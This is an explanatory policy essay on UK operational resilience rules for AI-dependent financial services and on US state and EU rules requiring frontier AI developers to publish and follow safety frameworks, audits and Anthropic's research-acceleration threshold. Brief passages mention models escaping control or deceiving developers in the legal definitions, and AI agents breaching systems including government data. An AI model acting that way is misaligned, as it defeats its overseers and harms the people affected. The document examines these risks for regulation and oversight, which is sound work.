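The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) explains that a firm must first name its important business services, which are those whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness or the country's financial stability. The FCA adds services whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm. Making payments would normally qualify, but payroll alone would not because it serves nobody outside the firm. The firm still has to include any internal work that an important service depends on. The PRA's example is a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk management team clears it.

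The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most the service can be disrupted before the harm becomes unacceptable. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add a volume or value, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. To find the limit, a firm can imagine the service stopping for one day, then two, and so on until the damage would be too great. It "should not consider the cause or probability of disruption". A firm may need two limits, one for each regulator. In another of the PRA's examples, a company that holds securities for investors judges that its customers would suffer after six hours and its own soundness after eight, and it can work to the shorter limit.

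Next the firm maps the people, technology, buildings and information behind each service, including what its suppliers provide. The firm stays responsible if a supplier fails. It then tests whether it could stay within its limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios of its own choosing. A test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems, and should focus on recovery rather than prevention. The firm fixes the weaknesses it finds, and its board approves the services, the limits and a written self-assessment.

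Firms had to set their limits by 31 March 2022 and be able to keep within them by 31 March 2025. A year after the second deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress. Firms had bought standby data centres and protected backups, and some had run joint tests with their suppliers. According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), the stronger firms had clear methods for setting limits and used scenario tests to inform them. But the FCA recognised that many firms would struggle to keep within their limits after a severe cyber attack or a major supplier outage. These scenarios matter most for firms that buy their AI from a supplier.

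### A bank that loses its fraud screening

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments an hour and has set a 24-hour limit on payment disruption. The bank's map shows that no payment can leave until an outside supplier's AI model has screened it for fraud, so the bank tests what would happen if the model stopped responding.

Its fallback is an older system with fixed rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. The bank needs six hours to decide to switch and get the old system running, and by then 600,000 payments are waiting. The old system can clear 120,000 an hour, but 100,000 new ones keep arriving, so the queue shrinks by only 20,000 an hour and takes another 30 hours to disappear. If payments arrive at a rate $a$ and the fallback starts after $h$ hours and clears them at a rate $c$, the total time until the queue is gone is

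$$T = \frac{hc}{c-a}$$

which comes to 36 hours here. To get back to normal within 24 hours, the bank would have to start the fallback within four hours or raise its capacity to just over 133,000 payments an hour.

The bank's wording of the limit determines whether 36 hours breaks it. If the old system processes payments in the order they arrived, no payment waits more than six hours, so the fallback meets a 24-hour limit on the delay to any one payment. It still misses a 24-hour limit on the return to normal service.

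The test should also include the staff, because testing the software alone would not show whether the bank has enough people to review payments. If the old rules hold 2% of payments for a person to check, and each reviewer checks 12 an hour, the bank needs 200 reviewers to keep up with 120,000 payments an hour.

These tests and calculations are the same whatever stopped the model.

### When the model runs but gives wrong answers

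Now suppose that an update makes the model approve a new kind of fraud. Payments still leave on time, so a measure of delay does not detect the failure. The PRA counts a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" as outside its impact tolerance, and expects firms to test for such failures as well as outages. But the bank still has to decide how many missed frauds amount to insufficient integrity, which raises the same disagreement about AI failure that the time limit avoided.

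Customers may not report a fraud for days, so the 24 hours could also pass before anyone at the bank notices the problem. Someone would then have to decide whether the disruption began with the update or when the bank noticed the problem.

The opposite mistake is much easier to catch. If the update made the model block a third of legitimate payments, customers would complain almost at once. The service would also drop to about two thirds of its normal capacity, which the bank could compare with a limit on volume.

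The bank could find missed frauds sooner by running the old rules alongside the model on a sample of payments and investigating any sudden rise in disagreement between the two. It could also test the model on a set of known frauds every morning. Both checks work best for familiar kinds of fraud.

Once the bank suspects the model, stopping payments may do less harm than letting them continue. The PRA accepts this and doesn't want a time limit to push a firm into restoring a service too early. That is sensible, but it makes the limit less strict for wrong answers than for outages. The Bank of England faced a similar problem after a 2022 stress test in which corrupted data disrupted a retail payments scheme. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, revised its own impact tolerance for payments as a result, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational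 Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

### Many banks with one fallback

Suppose five banks of this size all buy their fraud screening from supplier A and have contracts with supplier B to take over if A fails. B has spare capacity for 200,000 payments an hour. Each bank needs about 133,000 an hour, so each passes when it tests the switch on its own. If A fails, the five banks together need about 667,000 an hour, more than three times B's spare capacity.

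Each bank's self-assessment would be accurate for a failure that affected only that bank. The PRA asks a firm to consider several of its own services failing together, but a bank cannot easily find out who else has a contract with B. Even if B had enough capacity, it might run in the same data centre as A or make many of the same mistakes.

Some firms' reasoning makes this problem worse. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024) reports that some had left services off their lists because competitors could provide them if necessary. A competitor with the same problem could not do so. The FCA told firms not to exclude a service on one factor alone.

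Nobody has published a count of shared fallbacks, but several surveys show how much firms rely on outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a global survey, found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models and that the three largest cloud providers served more than 80%. These figures measure use, so they include firms that could lose the model without much trouble.

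Firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different jobs. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research that reached this conclusion. If one bank uses a model for credit scoring and another uses the same model for fraud detection, an outage of the model stops both tasks.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

The Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament responded in 2023 with a law that lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The regime began on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for 18 months. During that time, in October 2025, a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical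 Third Parties*.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists the designated suppliers as the UK-facing companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can now require these suppliers to test scenarios, report incidents in stages, assess themselves and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Banks keep their own responsibilities.

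If supplier B were on the list, regulators could ask it what would happen if all its customers switched over on the same morning. But the first four companies, listed in July, are all cloud providers. They sell access to AI models, but none mainly develops them. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, so the July list met only the cloud part of the request. Deputy governor Breeden (2026) confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability.

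From 2027, firms will have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If this includes fallback contracts as well as main suppliers, regulators could spot the five banks that all depend on B.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is similar. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing an important contract, a firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other things. It does not have to consider how many competitors use the same supplier. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers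 to oversee directly, and Linklaters counts 19 designated so far.

The UK's limits apply to disruptions from any cause, while the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers only those that involve information technology. The UK has also been slower to designate suppliers. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the UK timetable as indicative, whereas the EU works to fixed deadlines.

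### Stress tests for AI

Supervising suppliers makes outages less likely, but it doesn't show how banks would cope with one together. A joint exercise can show this by putting them all through the same scenario. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee told the Bank and the FCA to start AI-specific stress tests and abandon their "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). In April, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description but agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

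By early December 2026, the Bank of England and its partners were running or planning several exercises. The table draws on the Bank's page on CORST, its main stress test for operational disruption, and on two 2026 news reports, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* and Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*.

| Exercise | Scenario | Status |
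|---|---|---|
| CORST 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Running since April, findings due in summer 2027 |
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Took place in October 2026 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable models, at the same time | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| CORST 2027 | A frontier AI scenario | Planned |
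| Next system-wide exploratory scenario | AI-driven turmoil in markets is one option | Undecided in October |

People use "AI stress test" to mean different things. The Treasury Committee mainly wanted firms to prepare for market shocks, such as many AI trading agents selling at once. The Bank is studying such herding through simulations with other countries' authorities. The 2027 test seems mostly about attackers who use AI. Business Quarter describes it as covering sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause.

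Neither of these involves a bank whose own fraud model fails. The 2026 cloud scenario comes closer, since an AI supplier's outage would look much the same to its customers as a cloud outage. It could reveal the shared dependence on supplier B if the banks concerned take part and describe their fallbacks honestly. The 2022 test of corrupted data is the best model for an AI service that keeps running but gives wrong answers, though none of the announced scenarios clearly covers that kind of failure.

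CORST is also voluntary and exploratory. Firms may speak more openly when they don't expect a penalty, but an invited firm can decline. The Bank invites systemic firms in rotation, so five banks that share a fallback may not all be in the same test.

The regulators are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers. The planned exercises should show how serious this is, but they don't by themselves oblige anyone to buy a different fallback.

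### Who chooses the limit

Under an impact tolerance, the firm chooses the services, the limits and the scenarios, so it could pick a generous limit, test it against a mild scenario and produce an impressive self-assessment. The regime would then be a process-based requirement, even though an impact tolerance looks like an outcome-based one. There is some evidence for this objection, as the FCA found in 2024 that firms were setting a wide range of limits and did not always support them well, according to Financial Institutions News. The EU's draft standard on AI risk management has the same weakness because it also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider.

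Firms choose their own limit, but they must set it at the point where further disruption would cause unacceptable harm. They must explain their reasoning and get the board to approve the limit. For payments, they must also take account of the Financial Policy Committee's tolerance for disruption.

The best argument for the regime is that the bank has to write down its limit before anything goes wrong. After a real outage, a supervisor can compare the limit with how long the outage lasted. Ashfords' *FCA operational resilience deadline amid high-profile disruptions* mentions a service problem that lasted three days. An outage that long would breach a 24-hour limit. The miss rate that a supplier chooses for its scan reader is much harder to check, because some misses are never discovered.

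Regulators have also proposed that firms report serious incidents even when the disruption stays within their limits, according to The Payments Association's *UK Operational Resilience rules*. This would help supervisors spot limits that are too generous. For example, a bank would struggle to defend a 48-hour limit if its customers suffered badly in a 20-hour outage.

Overrunning the limit doesn't automatically break the rules, though. A firm only has to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios, so it could argue that an event was too extreme to count. The FCA has made this harder to argue by naming the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as plausible scenarios that firms should consider. But the PRA has accepted that rapid technological change may sometimes explain why a firm can't stay within its limit, and banks that depend on new AI models could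 easily make that argument.

Each limit also applies to a single disruption, so a bank could have ten 23-hour outages in a year without breaching a 24-hour limit. Its supervisors would surely object, but they would have to rely on other rules.

The defence is convincing for outages because both the limit and the disruption are measured in hours. It is much weaker for wrong answers because the bank decides what counts as insufficient integrity and may not know when the errors began.

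A health regulator could adapt this scheme by setting one limit on how long patients may wait for a scan reading when the AI service is down, rather than letting each hospital set its own. It could then run the drill in many hospitals on the same morning to find out whether they all plan to call the same agency for extra radiologists.

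## Laws that make frontier AI developers write and follow their own safety rules

New laws in three US states and a European code give frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, much more freedom than British banks have in setting their disruption limits. A bank chooses its own limit, but regulators define what the limit must mean, and anyone can check it by counting the hours of disruption. An AI developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how to test for them, which results should worry it and how to respond. It must write these choices down, follow them and report serious incidents.

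### One template in three states

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much broader bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions it takes in response, its use of outside assessors, and how it prevents theft of its unreleased models. Developers must review their frameworks every year and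 justify any important change within 30 days.

When the developer releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when the developer fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

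That last rule makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also encourages developers to be vague. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 50% on a test of weapon-making knowledge, while another promises to "consider appropriate precautions" if its tests raise concerns. A court could easily tell whether the first developer had broken its promise but could rarely tell whether the second had, so a careful lawyer would advise the first to use vaguer wording.

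New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature responded by bringing the act into line with California's law. The act is now more specific about which documents a company must produce, but it leaves the level of acceptable risk as open as California's law does.

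New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires developers to describe their approach "in detail" and creates an office that can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) lists the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the Act's marked differences from California's law.

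Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because developers operate in all three states.

The table compares these laws. The Illinois deadlines and fines come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed act.

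| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State's first report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
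| Who sets risk thresholds and tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company covered by the main duties, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The European code

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These providers file a framework with the Commission, set criteria for acceptable risk, and use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they have to repeat the risk process at major deployment decisions.

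The state laws require a developer only to describe its approach to thresholds, whereas the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires it to state what risk it will accept. The code also often requires measures that are "at least the state of the art", which gives an assessor something outside the company to compare them with. But the comparison is relative, so a developer could meet this standard with poor tests if every other developer's tests were also poor.

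Even the code's organisational duties have needed explaining. One requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of that duty and a detailed checklist for carrying it out. Companies could probably agree on such a checklist much sooner than on how much risk is acceptable.

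### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws partly define failure, using numerical thresholds. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

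Deaths and financial losses can be counted only after a disaster, so the developer has to estimate their probability beforehand. The laws neither give a method for doing this nor define how likely a "material" risk is.

The definition also leaves out most of what a hospital would worry about. Suppose 200 hospitals use a scan reader that runs on a frontier model, and a bad update seriously harms 60 patients. That exceeds the 50-person figure, but the event probably wouldn't count because the model hasn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. An outage that disrupted emergency departments across several states wouldn't count either. A developer could comply with all three laws without considering how its customers would cope if its model stopped working.

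For AI resilience, these laws are therefore mostly useful as an experiment that could show whether rules companies write for themselves lead to shared limits.

### Promises made outside the statutes

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The pledges set no pass mark for the tests.

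Companies also set rules for themselves. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes one from Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework. Under that rule, once a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, a governance body must judge its safety case adequate before general release. California can seek a fine if a large developer breaks a rule like this in its own published framework.

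Some promises would be easy to check. If a developer promises to stop a model's output within a minute of an order to halt, an auditor could give the order and time the response, and another auditor should get about the same result. Outsiders might think a minute is too slow, but they would have a specific time limit to dispute.

### What an auditor can check

Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). In financial auditing, generally accepted auditing standards are established rules for gathering and weighing evidence, and separate accounting rules define what the figures should show. Auditors of frontier AI don't yet have an established equivalent of either set of rules.

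Auditors can still check whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose the framework commits the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons, treat a score of 60% as a warning, and add filters before releasing any model that scores higher. The auditor can read the test logs, confirm that the latest model scored 64%, and check when the filters were added. If they went live a week after the model did, the developer breached its framework. The auditor can also compare the company's public summary with the unredacted results.

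But the auditor has no outside standard for judging whether 60% was a sensible limit, or whether the test measures anything relevant to building a weapon. If the developer had chosen 70%, it could have released the same model without filters, and the audit would have found no violation.

Under the Illinois bill, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, such as who can approve a release. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, but it may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions are reasonable for secrets this valuable, but they make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work.

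*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice. The second requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company says. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so a clean audit in 2028 will depend partly on the company having told the truth.

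Audits and standards can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed standard written for ChatGPT when it launched in 2022 would have been quite inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had changed the underlying model and let ChatGPT work with images.

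Manheim and colleagues recommend auditing how a company develops its models as well as the finished models, partly because some problems, such as tampered training data, may be invisible in the finished model. They also propose an audit standards board, a permanent independent body that would keep revising the rules for audits. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

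A board could update a test in months, while a legislature might take years. But it would face the same disagreements as any other committee. NERC is a permanent standards body with technical staff and decades of measurements, and its draft ride-through rule still failed three ballots. An AI board would also need experts who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them, and such people are scarce. A board is probably still the best of the proposals, because it would give someone the job of turning any agreement into a requirement.

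Lawmakers have started to create a market for AI auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate expert bodies to evaluate AI systems, though it doesn't require developers to use them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. Kalkar and colleagues note that nobody has yet fully established the criteria these bodies would apply, or harmonised them between the states and the federal government.

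They also object to the focus on frontier models and catastrophes. They think a finding should apply only to one version of a system in one use, because the same model can be harmless for drafting emails and risky for screening job applicants. This would suit the hospitals much better than an audit of the model's developer. It would also mean many more audits, though Kalkar and colleagues would limit them to high-risk uses. People from organisations that assess AI, which would gain from a mandate, helped write both this paper and Brundage's, but that doesn't make the gaps they describe less real.

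### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Faster research would leave less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered this danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Much of the other evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, was private, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

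It isn't obvious what to measure instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implied for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so output rises by less than the amount of code. In a simple economic model, output $Y$ depends on code $C$ and other work $W$:

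$$Y = C^{a}\,W^{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of coding in the research. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^a$, which is 2 if $a$ is one third and about 2.8 if $a$ is one half.

Kwa tried several models, and all of them implied more than a doubling, assuming that the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. The assumption about code quality is a serious weakness, since AI can produce long-winded code very easily.

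On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

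| Measure | Reported figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic |
| A researcher's total output | More than doubled | Kwa |
| Speed of model improvement on well-specified tasks | About doubled | METR |

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

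This episode is the best argument so far for self-written rules. Because Anthropic had a written threshold and published its reasoning, METR had specific claims to criticise. Within nine months of the February report, outsiders had seen internal data and published an estimate, and Anthropic had declared that the threshold applied. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused the declaration, but Anthropic couldn't have made it without a written threshold.

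It still didn't settle the main factual question of whether the speed-up that had already happened was enough to meet the threshold. METR reported an observed doubling, while Anthropic relied on expectations. The two statements may be compatible, since faster improvement on well-specified tasks need not mean equally faster research progress overall. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

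Anthropic's reason for the redaction was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is sensible if rapid progress is the danger, but the redaction also protects a commercial lead. California's law lets companies redact required documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. The Illinois bill would at least let an auditor see the unredacted versions of a developer's published material.

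A threshold based on expectations is cautious because the company can act before the speed-up happens, but it is hard to audit. An auditor can check who made the forecast and what data they used, but can't tell whether it is right until the speed-up either happens or doesn't. A grid engineer who forecasts a frequency can later check it against a meter that everyone trusts. To check a speed-up forecast the same way, Anthropic and METR would first have to agree on what to measure.

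### The case for self-written rules, and its critics

Frontier developers fit Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for process rules well. Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to judge safety by counting them, the companies know far more about their models than any regulator, and the technology changes too fast for a fixed design rule. The one technical limit in the state laws, $10^{26}$ operations, shows how hard it is to keep a fixed rule current. California already requires its Department of Technology to recommend every year whether the definition that uses this limit needs updating, while a developer can revise its own threshold and publish the reasons within 30 days.

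The obvious danger is that companies will comply only on paper. A company can publish a framework on all ten subjects, hold the meetings, file the summaries and still make the same release decisions it would have made without the law. The Illinois audits should catch a company that ignores its framework, but not one that follows a framework with no demanding requirements.

In a 2025 essay, Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions or described a way to estimate probabilities. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, but it represents only the views of its named authors.

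They also found that several frameworks treated a model's test score as its true ability. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out. A framework that relaxes precautions after a low score therefore treats a lower bound on the model's ability as an upper bound. They also object that Anthropic excluded persuasion from its framework's commitments because the risk was poorly understood, even though the company recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous. They argue that a poorly understood risk calls for a wide estimate, and that leaving it out in effect counts it as zero.

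Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI with current understanding, so no realistic framework would satisfy them. Their point about residual risk doesn't depend on that belief, because a company that decides to release a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down.

They want companies to publish numbers even when the numbers are guesses, as they say NASA and other mature organisations do. This would make it much easier to see where two companies disagree. But people can also come to trust a guessed number more than they should, as happened with the grid rule's unstudied limit of 5 Hz per second. To reduce that danger, companies could publish a range with their reasons, and regulators could treat it as a forecast to be checked later.

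The frameworks in the essay date from 2025 or earlier, before any of the state laws, and the companies have revised some of them since. But the laws don't require the missing numbers. The EU code comes closest because it requires criteria for acceptable risk, but each company chooses its own.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the numbers are missing. It reports a lack of stable scientific consensus, and safety practices that don't fit established risk management or may undermine it. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, had been one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter, so this criticism doesn't come from an opponent of process rules.

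The paper sorts the open problems into those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. This distinction is useful for lawmakers because audits and larger fines can fix the last kind of problem but can't settle scientific disagreements.

### Whether the reports will lead to shared limits

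Defenders of process rules have a good reply to much of this, which is that regulators need data to set sensible limits and that published frameworks and incident reports should supply it. Recorded disturbances supplied the data for the power grid's ride-through rule.

There is little evidence of this yet for AI. By early December 2026, none of the three states had reached the date for its first incident report, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. No legislature had turned a threshold from a company's framework into a general limit. The Anthropic case shows that publication can improve the evidence about one company, but it hasn't produced a measure that other companies use.

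The reports may also cover fewer incidents than their supporters hope. A critical safety incident has to involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Kalkar and colleagues mention a series of recent breaches by AI agents, including one that hacked into government data. A breach like that could easily fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt. NERC's old reporting thresholds similarly missed losses of solar power.

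California will publish only anonymised incident totals. This protects companies that report honestly, but it will stop outside researchers from linking an incident to the framework that failed to prevent it. The frameworks will be hard to compare because each company defines its own thresholds. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted "standardized, and objective reporting", but it standardised the list of subjects and left the measurements to each company.

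New York is in the best position to improve this, because its new office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. The office could ask every developer to report the same few things after an incident, such as the model version, the number of customers affected, how long it took to notice the problem and how long it took to stop it. It could also ask developers to report near misses and outages that disrupted essential services. The office has about a year to choose the questions, because its first public report is due in 2028.
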